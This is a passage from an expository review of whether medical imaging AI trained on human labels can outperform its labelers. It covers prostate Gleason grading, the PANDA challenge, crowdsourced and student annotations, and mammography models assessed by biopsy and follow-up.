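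The specialists' average kappa with each other was 0.67, while general pathologists usually score between 0.4 and 0.5 or a little higher. These kappas use linear weights, which penalize one-step errors more heavily than quadratic weights do, so they are usually lower than quadratic ones. In 13 of the 36 disputed biopsies, the specialists disagreed about whether some glands were poorly formed (pattern 4) or only looked that way because the slice had cut through them at an angle.

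### From a pathology report to labeled glands

A pathology report gives a grade for a biopsy but does not say which glands have which pattern. Bulten, Pinckaers and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies using Deep Learning*, wanted a model that could label individual glands, without asking pathologists to outline them in thousands of biopsies. They used 5,209 biopsies from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands for training and tuning. Trained nonexperts outlined each biopsy on the slide, and the team matched it to a grade in the original report. The team then built labels for the glands in stages:

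1. An existing network marked the rough area of the tumor, and another removed everything except epithelium, the tissue that forms the glands.
2. In biopsies with a single pattern, such as 3 + 3, all the remaining tumor tissue got that pattern as its label. The team trained a first model on these biopsies alone.
3. The first model labeled the glands in all the training biopsies, including those with mixed patterns. A program used the reports to remove clearly wrong labels. If the model saw cancer in a biopsy that the report called benign, that tissue became an extra training example of benign tissue.
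4. The team trained the final model on the resulting labels.

The final model measures what percentage of the epithelium has each pattern and uses fixed rules to turn these percentages into a grade. For example, it calls a biopsy benign if less than 10% of the epithelium looks cancerous.

### More accurate than its labels

For the reference standard, three specialists, each with more than 20 years' experience, graded 550 other biopsies. They agreed completely on 61%, and the team settled small differences on another 25% by majority vote. The specialists reconsidered most of the rest after seeing each other's grades, and met to discuss the 27 that were still unresolved. The team excluded 15 biopsies that no one could grade reliably.

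Bulten and colleagues also labeled these test biopsies from the original reports, as they had the training set. Those labels had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.853 with the specialists' consensus and gave the right grade group 72% of the time. The model's kappa was 0.918. This directly compares a model with the kind of labels it learned from, which Google's retinal study did not do. The model also had no specialist-graded tuning set, although the networks that found the tumor and epithelium had learned from other annotations.

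The pathologists may have been more accurate than the labels taken from their reports, so a model that outperforms the labels does not necessarily outperform the pathologists. Some reports were too brief or inconsistent to show clearly which grade belonged to which biopsy. Some of the wrong labels were therefore grades matched to the wrong biopsy, an error that a model can average out.

The team also compared the model with a panel of 13 other pathologists and two trainees, from ten countries, on 100 of the test biopsies. The model's kappa with the consensus was 0.854, against a median of 0.819 for the panel, and it scored higher than 10 of the 15 members. It did significantly better than members with less than 15 years' experience and about as well as the others.

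On exact accuracy, however, the model beat only three of the 15. It often confused grade group 2 with 3, or 4 with 5, and quadratic kappa barely penalizes these one-step errors. Confusing group 1 with group 2 can change a patient's treatment, but most of the model's errors were between other groups.

### Twenty-nine pathologists and whole prostates

Nagpal, Foote and colleagues (2019), in *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for improving Gleason scoring*, found an advantage in exact accuracy, but on slides from surgically removed prostates rather than biopsies. Pathologists spent about 900 hours outlining patterns on 912 slides, which yielded 112 million small image patches for training. A second stage was trained on 1,159 slides that pathologists had graded, and learned to turn the amounts of each pattern into a grade.

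At least three pathologists gave a first opinion on each of 331 test slides, and a specialist then reviewed the slide with their comments and set the final grade. The model matched that grade on 70% of slides, with grade groups 4 and 5 merged. In a separate set of reviews, 29 general pathologists averaged 61%. Ten of them graded every slide, and the model was more accurate than eight of those ten. This shows the model was more accurate than typical general pathologists, but the comparison did not include the labels it was trained on.

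The model also seems to have learned how often pathologists choose each pattern, as expected when a model is trained on conflicting labels. When three pathologists all labeled a region pattern 3, the model predicted pattern 3 with confidence. As more of them chose pattern 4, its confidence shifted gradually toward pattern 4.

### One pathologist's grades

Lars Egevad of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm graded every biopsy in a Swedish screening study and marked the cancer on the slides with a pen. In *Pathologist-Level Grading of Prostate Biopsies with Artificial Intelligence*, Ström, Kartasalo and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 6,682 of these biopsies, plus 271 slides, mostly of high-grade cancer, that Egevad had also graded. They used one labeler so that the model would not see conflicting labels for the same kind of tissue. But if Egevad consistently graded some kind of gland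 too high, no other labeler's grades would offset the error.

On 1,631 test biopsies, the model had an AUC of 0.997 for detecting cancer, but the reference was Egevad's reports. Ström and colleagues acknowledge that the model could not exceed Egevad's sensitivity in that test, because any cancer Egevad had missed counted as benign.

The team compared the model with other pathologists on the 87 biopsies that Egevad and 22 other specialists had graded. The specialists' average kappas with each other ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. The model scored 0.62 and Egevad scored 0.73, so the model was less accurate than its labeler by this measure. An exact copy of Egevad would also have scored about 0.73, so the shortfall came mainly from the model's own errors rather than from habits it learned from Egevad's labels.

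The later analysis by Egevad and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On the 51 biopsies where the specialists mostly agreed, the model's kappa was 0.66, lower than any specialist's. On the 36 disputed biopsies, its kappa was 0.53, the sixth highest of 24. The model gave six of the 87 biopsies a grade that none of the specialists, including Egevad, had chosen. The comparison was a little uneven, because the specialists graded photographs of the tissue while the model analyzed scans of the slides.

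The model may still have learned some of Egevad's grading habits. When the specialists were split between 3 + 4 and 4 + 3, for example, it chose the higher grade in six of seven cases. Researchers could check whether the model agreed with Egevad more often than with equally skilled specialists on the same biopsies, which an average over the whole panel can't show.

### Two kinds of labels in the PANDA challenge

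The Dutch and Swedish groups then combined their data for the PANDA challenge, a public competition that Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) describe in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*. The groups released 10,616 biopsies in April 2020, and 1,010 teams entered. The grades for the 5,160 Dutch biopsies came from routine reports, and Egevad graded the 5,456 Swedish ones.

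The Dutch and Swedish halves of the data differed in more than their labels. In *Label Distribution Learning for Automatic Cancer Grading of Histopathological Images* (2023), Nishio, Matsuo and colleagues trained one of the winning team's networks on the Dutch biopsies alone. Its kappa was 0.820 on Dutch biopsies held out of training but only 0.240 on the Swedish ones. Spreading each training label over neighboring grades, to allow for inconsistent labeling, raised the Swedish kappa to 0.364.

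Label noise probably explains little of that collapse. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification* also reports that another system, which Singhal and colleagues trained on Dutch and Indian biopsies, reached a kappa of 0.93 on Swedish ones. The two hospitals used different scanners, so the network that Nishio and colleagues tested may have depended too much on how the Dutch images looked.

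### How the leading teams handled suspect labels

The winning team trained a network on four-fifths of the biopsies and used it to grade the remaining fifth, then repeated this until every biopsy had a prediction from a network that had not seen its label, since a network can memorize a wrong label it has trained on. The team then removed biopsies whose label was far from the prediction and trained new networks on the rest.

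The winners' code page, yukkyo and kentaroy47's *Kaggle PANDA 1st place solution*, shows that they set different cutoffs for the two hospitals. For one of their two final models, they removed 20% of the Dutch labels. This method can catch a benign biopsy labeled as grade group 5, but not a labeling mistake that the network has learned. It can also discard correct labels for unusual cancers.

Other teams kept doubtful biopsies but reduced their influence. The summaries from the PANDA challenge's *MICCAI workshop* describe several methods:

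| Place | Kappa | Treatment of noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.941 | Removed labels far from held-out predictions |
| 2nd | 0.938 | Used a training penalty less sensitive to wrong labels, and replaced some labels with a model's predictions |
| 6th | 0.933 | Used training methods meant to resist label noise, including blending pairs of images and their labels |
| 11th | 0.930 | Removed some labels and gradually adjusted others toward the model's predictions |

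The sixth-place team reports that its noise-resistant training worked better than ordinary training. The gain can't have been essential to a good score, though, since a team that mentions no such method in its summary came 17th with 0.928.

Researchers still use the teams' lists of suspect labels. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) discards 603 slides on the winners' list, and the benchmark guide *PANDA (Prostate cANcer graDe Assessment)* removes about 10% of the slides using the sixth-place team's list. A model tested on the remaining slides may look better partly because hard cases were removed.

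This kind of cleaning leaves any consistent bias in place. For *PANDA-PLUS*, researchers relabeled 546 of the biopsies gland by gland and got consistently lower grades than the original labels, especially among high-grade cancers. Trained students annotated the biopsies, and a pathologist with more than 30 years' experience made the final check, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). One pathologist's review doesn't prove that the original grades were too high, but if they were, a network trained on them would predict the same high grades and flag few of them as errors.

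### External results in the United States and Europe

The organizers reran 15 teams' models on biopsies the teams had never seen. On new biopsies from the original two hospitals, the models' average kappa with specialist panels was 0.931. Average kappa was 0.862 on 741 American biopsies and 0.868 on 330 from another Swedish collection. The 0.868 result is weak evidence about whether the models surpassed their labels, because Egevad alone set the reference grades for that collection after supplying half of the training labels.

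In the United States, six North American specialists set the reference. Two graded each biopsy, and a third reviewed those on which they disagreed. The specialists could also use immunohistochemistry, which stains particular proteins to help identify cancer. The reference diagnosis of cancer therefore did not depend only on the image given to the models.

General pathologists graded some of the same biopsies:

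| | Models' kappa | General pathologists' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 70 Dutch biopsies, 13 pathologists from eight countries | 0.876 | 0.765 |
| 237 American biopsies, 20 American pathologists | 0.828 | 0.820 |

The models' lead was statistically significant on the Dutch biopsies but disappeared on the American ones. The models did worse on the American biopsies, and the American pathologists did better than the international group had.

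The models missed 1.9% of the American cancers on average, compared with 7.3% for the pathologists, but they raised more false alarms. A typical model had 96.4% sensitivity and 75.0% specificity, compared with 91.9% and 95.0% for a typical pathologist. In 100 biopsies with cancer and 100 without, the model would find four or five more cancers than the pathologist and raise 20 more false alarms. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues point out that the teams had only European data for setting their thresholds, and suggest adjusting the thresholds with samples from each new site.

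More recent work tests models on slides from more laboratories. *The impact of tissue detection on diagnostic artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) describes a model trained on 55,798 slides from Sweden and Norway and evaluated on another 18,848. Some of the training slides come from the screening study in which Egevad graded every biopsy, so this model may also have inherited his grading habits.

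*Artificial intelligence in prostate biopsy*, a 2026 review, reports strong agreement between models and specialists in several validation studies. But *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025), a protocol for a large multisite test, warns that models often do worse on outside data. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025) raises the same concern and plans a further test on the ProMort patient cohort. Such tests can show whether a model works in a new hospital, but when the reference is a pathologist's grade, they can't show whether the model judges a cancer's danger better than pathologists do.

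### Predicting recurrence and death

A Gleason grade is meant to predict how a cancer will behave, so checking grades against patients' later outcomes is a stricter test. Researchers often measure how well grades predict outcomes with the c-index, which is the chance that, of two patients whose outcomes can be compared, the one whose cancer recurred or caused death sooner had the higher grade. Tied grades count as half. The c-index uses the same scale as the AUC.

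Nagpal and colleagues compared how well grades from the model, general pathologists and specialists predicted whether a cancer would progress or recur after surgery. The specialists' grades had the highest c-index, at 0.69, followed by the model's at 0.65 and the general pathologists' at 0.63. The model's lead over the general pathologists was only a trend.

Eklund, Kartasalo and colleagues argued in *The importance of study design in the application of artificial intelligence methods* (2019) that even this comparison could be biased against pathologists. They gave the example of basketball, where height helps predict which 12-year-old boys play well, but not among only the tallest. Pathologists' biopsy grades had similarly helped decide which men had surgery, so a pathologist's grade might predict less among those men than among all patients.

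In *Reply*, Nagpal, Liu and colleagues (2019) answered that the pathologists in their study had graded the slides only for research and not influenced anyone's treatment. That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because these pathologists probably judged tissue much as the original ones had. Nagpal, Liu and colleagues agreed that treatment after surgery could have affected the result and that the sample was small.

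Wulczyn and colleagues ran a larger test in Graz, Austria, with a new model trained on the same 112 million image patches. For 1,517 men treated with surgery, they compared the model's risk score with the grade in the original pathology report. The c-index for death from prostate cancer was 0.87 for the model and 0.79 for the reports. The confidence interval for the difference was wide, from 0.01 to 0.15, because only 53 of the men had died of the disease. The difference was the same among men with no known treatment after surgery.

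Of the 436 men listed in the reports as grade groups 3 to 5, the model put 181 in its two lowest risk groups. None of them died of prostate cancer during the study. If the result holds up elsewhere, the model could spare some men further treatment.

The model learned to recognize Gleason patterns from pathologists' labels, but the researchers used the Graz patients' deaths to decide how much each pattern should add to the risk score, which gave the model information the pathologists lacked. They left each patient out when calculating that patient's score, so the score did not depend on the patient's own outcome. They also reported similar results when they converted the pattern percentages directly into grade groups, which suggests that the extra information does not explain the model's whole lead over the pathologists.

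The reports came from routine practice between 2000 and 2014, while grading rules were changing. Wulczyn and colleagues also did not compare the model with specialists. The best-supported conclusion is that a model trained on pathologists' labels can predict deaths better than routine grades can.

Other researchers have stopped trying to reproduce Gleason grades. *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* (2024) used AI and data from 2,647 men, followed for at least ten years after surgery, to develop a new system with four risk groups. It reports that the new groups predict outcomes better than the five grade groups. Such a system can improve on pathologists' predictions without identifying Gleason patterns any more accurately than they do.

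## Labels from crowds, games and trainees

Specialists' time is expensive, so some developers get their labels from medical students, volunteers or anyone with a phone. These labelers are usually less accurate than specialists, which should make them easier for a model to outperform. A crowd's combined answers may match those of experts. Far fewer studies have tested whether a model trained on those answers is more accurate than the crowd.

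### Making the task workable

Many amateurs who can't diagnose a disease can answer a narrow question about what they see. *Crowdsourcing for translational research* describes a website called Trailblazer, where volunteers looked for cancer in images of small tissue samples overlaid with a 6-by-6 grid. They marked each square red if it contained cancer, green if it contained only other cells, and blank if it was empty. A gallery of cancerous and healthy examples stayed on the screen.

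Labelers also need practice. In *Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs*, users outlined diseased skin in eight training photographs, each with a dermatologist's description of what to look for. After each attempt, they saw the expert's outline and their accuracy score. They then competed for cash prizes in 24-hour contests.

Organizers often score labelers on images with known answers, mixed in with the rest. Labelers can't tell which images these are, so they have to try equally hard on all of them. *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* (Ørting, Doyle and colleagues, 2019) covers 57 studies. Some combined the labelers' answers using majority votes, averages or votes weighted by each labeler's reliability, while others did not combine them.

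In those studies, 28% of the applications used microscope images and none used breast scans. Scans with many slices, such as those of the brain, were also less common than in medical imaging research generally. Crowds have therefore mostly worked on images that are easy to show on a screen, and their results may not carry over to harder ones.

### Lung ultrasound as a phone game

DiagnosUs is an iPhone app on which people compete to label medical images. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (2024), Duggan, Jin and colleagues used it to label 2,384 short ultrasound clips. Some of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, which makes the app. Users looked for B-lines, bright streaks running down from the surface of the lung, which can be a sign of congestion. They labeled each clip as having no B-lines, separate ("discrete") B-lines or merged ("confluent")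 ones. Six experts labeled 393 of the clips, 195 for teaching and 198 for testing, and their majority vote served as the reference label.

In 138 hours, 426 users gave 99,238 opinions. The app scored each user on the last 50 clips it had an answer for, and counted an opinion only if the user's score was at least 80% at the time. That left 34,363 opinions from 114 users. A new clip received a crowd label when one answer led by three votes or when 15 opinions had come in. The prizes cost $1,100 in total, and no one won more than $25.

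Once the crowd had settled on a label for a new clip, the app used that label to teach and score other users, which could spread a shared error. If most users overlooked faint B-lines, anyone who noticed them would lose points and might lose the right to vote.

The table shows how often the crowd and the experts matched the panel on the test clips:

| Panel's answer | Clips | Average single expert | Crowd |
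|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| Discrete B-lines | 36 | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Confluent B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All | 198 | 85.0% | 87.9% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant, but each expert's own vote had helped set the reference. When the researchers scored each expert against the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8%, significantly below the crowd's 87.4%. Giving the three answers equal weight narrowed the gap only slightly, with the crowd at 76.9% and the experts at 71.2%. The combined crowd therefore matched the panel better than a typical expert did, even though it got half of the discrete B-lines wrong.

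Many users recognized those discrete B-lines but were outvoted. The share of users who voted "discrete" separated these clips from the others with an AUC of 0.95, so a rule that required fewer votes for "discrete" could have caught more of them. The researchers suggest sending clips with split votes to an expert. When at least 80% of the crowd agreed, its label matched the panel's 96% of the time.

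Adding more votes would not have helped much, since the crowd came close to its maximum accuracy of 88% with seven. Individual users leveled off at about 81%. If seven voters were each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and erred independently, their majority would be right on 97% of clips. The crowd fell short of that, so most of its remaining disagreements with the panel were probably ones that many users shared. Some may have been the panel's mistakes, since the experts also disagreed more on those clips.

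Of the 114 users whose opinions counted, 60 reported medical experience. The six experts also gave 2,358 opinions, almost enough to label every clip once. Much of that work went into testing the crowd, and the method would save more expert time on a much larger collection.

Duggan, Jin and colleagues did not train a model on the labels, so their study can't show whether a model would beat this crowd. A related project, *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-line Segmentation* (2023), also aimed to compare the crowd with experts, but its users drew the B-lines instead of classifying the clips.

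### Medical students outlining breast tumors

In *Structured crowdsourcing enables convolutional segmentation of histology images*, Amgad, Elfandy and colleagues (2019) trained models on the work of 20 medical students, three junior pathology residents and two senior pathologists, who outlined types of tissue in slides from 151 breast cancers. The residents and pathologists took the 21 hardest slides, and everyone shared the rest. Students could ask questions in an online chat, and the senior pathologists corrected their outlines.

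All 25 people also outlined the same ten areas without help. The researchers compared outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. The median scores were:

| Tissue | Two senior pathologists | Student and senior pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor | 0.87 | 0.86 |
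| Stroma (supporting tissue) | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Areas rich in lymphocytes (immune cells) | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Necrosis (dead tissue) | 0.91 | 0 |

Students matched the pathologists on tumor, but many overlooked necrosis or confused it with stroma. The first column comes from a single pair of pathologists, so it is only a rough standard. Similarly, corrections to the main set of slides barely changed the tumor outlines, but the typical corrected blood vessel outline had no overlap with the original labels.

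The researchers then trained one model on the students' outlines of the ten areas and another on the senior pathologists'. On the corrected slides, the models had almost identical Dice scores, 0.820 and 0.822. The students' labels were therefore about as useful for training, at least for the common tissues that cover most of a slide. An overall score can be high even when a model does poorly on rare tissue.

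A third model, trained on outlines that senior pathologists had corrected, provides the best evidence on whether a model beat the students. On the ten shared areas, its median Dice score with the senior pathologists was 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the students. On tumor alone, it scored 0.85 and the students scored 0.86. The model's overall lead may come from the pathologists' corrections rather than from averaging out the students' errors.

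### Labeling single cells

The group's next project, *NuCLS* (Amgad, Atteya and colleagues, 2022), labeled cell nuclei instead of areas of tissue. It collected more than 220,000 labels from 32 medical students and graduates and seven pathologists. A program suggested an outline and a type for each nucleus. Labelers clicked to accept a good outline or drew a box around the nucleus if the outline was poor. Where several people had labeled the same area, the researchers combined their answers with the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each labeler's error rates. Accuracy improved little beyond six students per area.

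The students found nuclei about as well as the pathologists did. Their combined labels identified the type of nucleus with an AUC of 0.93 when common types dominated the average, but only 0.75 when every type counted equally. Adding more students would not help with a rare type that most of them don't recognize.

The program's suggestions raised the AUC of the students' combined labels from 0.92 to 0.95. They also influenced students more than pathologists. The kappa between labels made with and without suggestions was 0.74 for students and 0.87 for pathologists. Although suggestions can correct students' mistakes, a bad one can lead many students to make the same mistake, which a vote can't remove.

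An earlier preprint, *NuCLS* by Amgad, Atteya and colleagues (2021), reports that correcting the labels made little difference to how well models trained on them found nuclei. Average precision was 0.748 on corrected labels and 0.729 on uncorrected ones. The researchers traced some of the errors to a few students who were unusually poor at finding nuclei.

They also tested the model trained on corrected labels against the pathologists' combined answers:

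| | Students | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding nuclei (average precision) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Identifying type, common types dominate (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Identifying type, all types equal (AUC) | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The model did worse than the students on common nuclei but better across all types taken together. The comparison is rough because the model was tested on only about 600 nuclei. Its advantage on rare types may again come from the corrections. It was still weak on some types that students labeled unreliably, such as dividing cells and macrophages (immune cells that can look like tumor cells up close).

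### Two early experiments

*AggNet* (Albarqouni, Baur and colleagues, 2016) was one of the first attempts to train a neural network on crowd votes. The researchers used a paid crowdsourcing platform to collect votes on whether breast cancer images showed mitosis, or cell division. Their network had an extra layer that combined the votes during training, instead of starting from one fixed answer per image. They concluded that combining votes this way was necessary because conventional training can struggle with noisy labels. They studied how to train on a crowd's votes and left open whether the network could outperform the crowd.

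*Max-MIG* (2019) tested AggNet on simulated crowds. AggNet worked reasonably well when labelers erred independently, but fell far behind the paper's own method when labelers made the same mistakes.

In the other experiment, Rajchl, Koch and colleagues simulated the labelers (*Employing Weak Annotations for Medical Image Analysis Problems*, 2017). They reduced experts' outlines of the liver in CT scans to quick annotations, such as a box around the liver. To imitate less skilled labelers, they put the annotation on the wrong organ, or left it out, in up to half of the slices. A program then used the annotations to outline the whole liver.

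When every slice had an annotation, an error rate above 10% ruined the result. With the same high error rate, annotating fewer slices sometimes worked better. The program pooled the marks from all slices, so each mistaken mark on a kidney remained as an example of liver. A network trained on many images can instead learn which label is most common for similar images, which is why the network in the digit experiment learned well from labels that were 80% wrong.

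Rajchl and colleagues then compared each annotation with those on similar slices from other patients and discarded the inconsistent ones. When a quarter of the slices had boxes and up to a quarter of those boxes were wrong, the program's outlines were about as accurate as those from an established method that relied on many expert outlines. At the highest error rate, 50%, the program could still produce Dice scores above 0.9.

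The simulated errors were random, which made them easier to detect. Real amateurs might mistake the same organ for the liver at the same level of the body in many patients, and the check could accept the mistake because the similar slices would also contain it. The experiment had no real crowd and no trained network, so it can't settle either question about crowds. It does show that mislabeled images can be worth removing even when no image has a second label.

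Real nonexperts have since tried a similar division of work. In *Anytime, Anywhere, Anyone* (2024), four people, including two software engineers and a medical student, drew boxes around organs such as the liver and spleen. Segment Anything, a general-purpose model, turned the boxes into outlines.

### Mistakes that amateurs share

Amateurs struggle with rare findings because they have seen few examples of them. In the tissue project, students almost always left out uncommon structures such as nerves and lymph vessels. Pale or scattered objects are also easy to overlook. In the shared areas of *NuCLS*, 53% of the lymphocytes were marked by at least 16 students, compared with 21% of the fibroblasts, which stain more lightly.

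Other mistakes happen because different types of cells look alike. Students labeled plasma cells as lymphocytes, and active fibroblasts as tumor cells. A plasma cell's nucleus can look like a lymphocyte's, so a labeler may need to look at the rest of the cell to tell them apart. Labelers who see only the nucleus may all make the same mistake every time.

Projects can avoid some of these errors by giving amateurs only the easier cases. *Development of HepatIA* describes a Brazilian collection of liver scans in which medical students labeled healthy patients and those with benign or probably benign findings. Radiologists and a resident labeled the suspicious cases, and radiologists reviewed the students' work. Someone has to know which cases are hard before assigning them, and the original radiology reports can provide that information.

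A different type of image can also help with labeling. Amgad and colleagues suggest using stains for particular proteins to identify cells that even pathologists find ambiguous. For the liver, *TriALS* (2026) uses scans taken after an injection of contrast dye, which can make lesions easier to see. The researchers aligned each patient's scans and copied lesion outlines from the clearest one to the others, including the scan without dye. Ten radiology residents and fellows then corrected the outlines.

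Trainees' outlines agreed less with each other on scans without dye, with an average Dice score of 0.57, than on one of the scans with dye, where it was 0.74. A model trained on outlines copied from the scans with dye could learn to find lesions on plain scans that its labelers would miss. It would then outperform people reading the plain scans partly because its labels came from better images.

### When a model makes the first pass

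In the studies that Ørting and colleagues reviewed, 90% of the rating and drawing tasks had people create new labels. Newer projects often have a model label the images first and then have people correct the labels. A model drafted the outlines for *TriALS* and the liver outlines for *HepatIA*.

A model's draft outlines can be good for one structure and nearly useless for another. For *LiMT* (2025), a collection of liver scans, researchers used a model trained on an older public dataset to draft outlines. These agreed with the clinicians' outlines by 89.73% for the liver but by less than 10% for tumors. Clinicians could save time on the liver but still had to do most of the work of outlining tumors.

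Close agreement between a model's draft outline and a reviewer's corrected version is hard to interpret. In *AI-Generated Annotations Dataset for Diverse Cancer Radiology Collections* (2023), a radiologist and a nonexpert reviewed a model's liver outlines on seven MRI scans. The model's outlines had a Dice score of 0.91 with the radiologist's corrected versions and 0.90 with the nonexpert's. The drafts may have needed little correction, or both reviewers may have accepted the same errors.

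Researchers can tell these apart only if people label some images without seeing the draft. *NuCLS* included a set labeled this way, although its labelers had already seen suggestions on other images. Without such a set, a developer who trains a new model on corrected drafts may partly train it on the old model's mistakes.

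## Breast and lung cancer models judged by biopsy and follow-up

A biopsy can show that every reader was wrong about an image, because a pathologist examines the tissue itself. Screening programs also invite the same people back every one to three years, so a cancer that everyone overlooked is often found later. To build an outcome-confirmed reference, researchers use biopsies and follow-up to label old images by what happened to the patients afterward.

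### Sorting mammograms by what happened next

Lotter, Diab and colleagues (2021), in *Robust breast cancer detection in mammography and digital breast tomosynthesis*, sorted the mammograms for their main test into three groups:

- **Cancer:** a biopsy found cancer within three months of the mammogram.
- **Earlier image:** a woman in the cancer group had this mammogram 12 to 24 months before that one, and a radiologist read it as normal.
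- **Healthy:** a radiologist read the mammogram as normal, and the woman's next screening, 9 to 39 months later, was normal too.

In the earlier images, a model can find cancers that the original reader missed. Lotter and colleagues cite estimates that breast cancers typically exist for three years or more before a mammogram reveals them. When researchers have re-examined earlier mammograms that radiologists read as normal, they have found signs of the later-diagnosed cancer in 20% to 60% of them.

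An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one, often because the woman has noticed a lump. Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, because some were invisible or had not yet formed at the screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and classified each as a true negative, minimal signs or a false negative. A biopsy proves that the woman had cancer, but a reader still has to judge whether it could have been seen on the mammogram.

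The "healthy" labels are less certain than the cancer labels because women whose mammograms look normal don't get biopsies. A woman whose cancer grows slowly enough to stay hidden throughout the follow-up counts as healthy. A longer follow-up catches more of these cancers, but it also adds cancers that were too small to see on the original image, which lowers the measured sensitivity of both models and radiologists.

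### How readers shape the reference

Doctors usually take a biopsy only if someone found the image suspicious. The readers being evaluated therefore help determine which cancers the reference standard includes, a problem known as verification bias.

Suppose 100 women in a screening program have a visible cancer. A radiologist finds 80 of the cancers and a model finds 85. Both find the same 68, the radiologist alone finds 12, the model alone finds 17, and both miss 3. Only the radiologist's findings lead to biopsies. Of the 20 cancers the radiologist missed, 10 surface within a year, including 8 that the model had flagged, and the other 10 surface within three years.

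| When researchers count | Known cancers | Radiologist's sensitivity | Model's sensitivity | Model's correct detections counted as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first biopsies | 80 | 100% | 85% | 17 |
| After one year | 90 | 89% | 84% | 9 |
| After three years | 100 | 80% | 85% | 0 |

The model is better throughout, but a study with one year of follow-up would report the opposite.

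*Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* shows the same effect in 194,145 British screening examinations. The first of the two human readers found 90.8% of the 1,718 cancers detected at screening, and an AI system found 85.9%. The AI system had flagged 31.7% of the 293 interval cancers on the original mammograms, while the first reader had flagged 7.2%. Across both groups of cancers, the first reader's lead shrinks from 4.9 percentage points to 0.6 (78.6% against 78.0%).

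The bias is greatest when researchers score two readers together. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), the two original readers together have 100% sensitivity for cancers detected at screening, before anyone settles their disagreements. They could not have scored lower, because a cancer counted as detected at screening only if at least one of them had recalled the woman for more tests.

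### Five specialists and a model from DeepHealth

Lotter and colleagues, most of them at the company DeepHealth, trained their model in three stages. It first learned to classify small patches of mammograms, then to draw boxes around lesions on whole mammograms. Radiologists had marked the lesions on the images used in both stages. In the last stage, the model learned from many more mammograms labeled only "cancer" or "no cancer", and each image received the score of its highest-scoring box.

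The cancer labels came from biopsies and cancer registries. In most of the American data, a mammogram was labeled as cancer if doctors confirmed cancer within 15 months, even if radiologists had read it as normal, so the labels include some cancers that radiologists missed. Most of the "no cancer" labels did depend on radiologists, since they came from normal readings of women with no record of cancer. If this model beats radiologists, it has outperformed people who read the same images, but not the pathologists who supplied its most important labels.

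For the test, five radiologists who specialized in breast imaging read 131 mammograms with cancer, 120 earlier images from the same women and 154 mammograms from healthy women. All of them came from a Massachusetts health system that had supplied no training data. The team set the model's threshold to match each radiologist's specificity in turn:

| Radiologist | Specificity | Cancers found by radiologist | Cancers found by model | Earlier images: radiologist | Earlier images: model |
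|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 49.6% | 70.2% | 22.5% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 68.2% | 85.5% | 96.2% | 58.3% | 73.3% |
| 3 | 69.5% | 86.3% | 95.4% | 52.5% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 51.9% | 94.7% | 97.7% | 65.8% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 48.7% | 93.9% | 97.7% | 80.2% | 86.7% |

The model beat all five on both sets of images. It also beat every combination of them that the team simulated. At 90% specificity, it would have flagged 45.8% of the earlier images, with a margin of error from 29% to 57%.

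The paper's headline figure is a 14.2-point gain in sensitivity at the radiologists' average specificity. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer showed that comparing a model's curve with an average reader favors the model. The gains in the table are smaller but still large, averaging 9.5 points for the cancers and about 12 for the earlier images, for which the paper reports 17.5.

The choice of images also affected the result. A radiologist had originally found every cancer in the first group, so it left out cancers that only a model might catch, which favored the five specialists. The earlier images favored the model, because a radiologist had already missed something on each one and similarly trained colleagues might well miss it too. The model led on both groups, so its lead is hard to attribute to either bias.

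The radiologists' low specificity is a bigger concern. On average, they wrongly recalled about a third of the healthy women, compared with about a tenth in normal practice. They knew that the test contained unusually many cancers, and they had no patient histories or earlier reports.

### The DREAM challenge

Results were much less favorable in the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge of 2016 and 2017, a public competition in which 126 teams tried to predict which women would be diagnosed with cancer within 12 months. Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020) describe the challenge in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*. Teams submitted programs that were trained and run behind a firewall, so no one could study the test images. The challenge's training labels came from biopsies and did not show where the cancer was. Teams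 that also had outside mammograms with the tumors marked did significantly better, so readers' labels still helped.

The organizers set each program to the radiologists' sensitivity, which was 85.9% in the American data and 77.1% for the first reader in the Swedish data, and compared specificity:

| | American women | Swedish women |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 66.3% | 88.0% |
| Eight models combined | 76.1% | 92.5% |
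| One radiologist | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| Eight models combined with the radiologist's decision | 92.0% | 98.5% |

Even the combined models were clearly worse than one radiologist. Adding them to the radiologist's decision helped, which suggests they detected something the radiologist did not. They did not improve on the joint decision of two Swedish radiologists.

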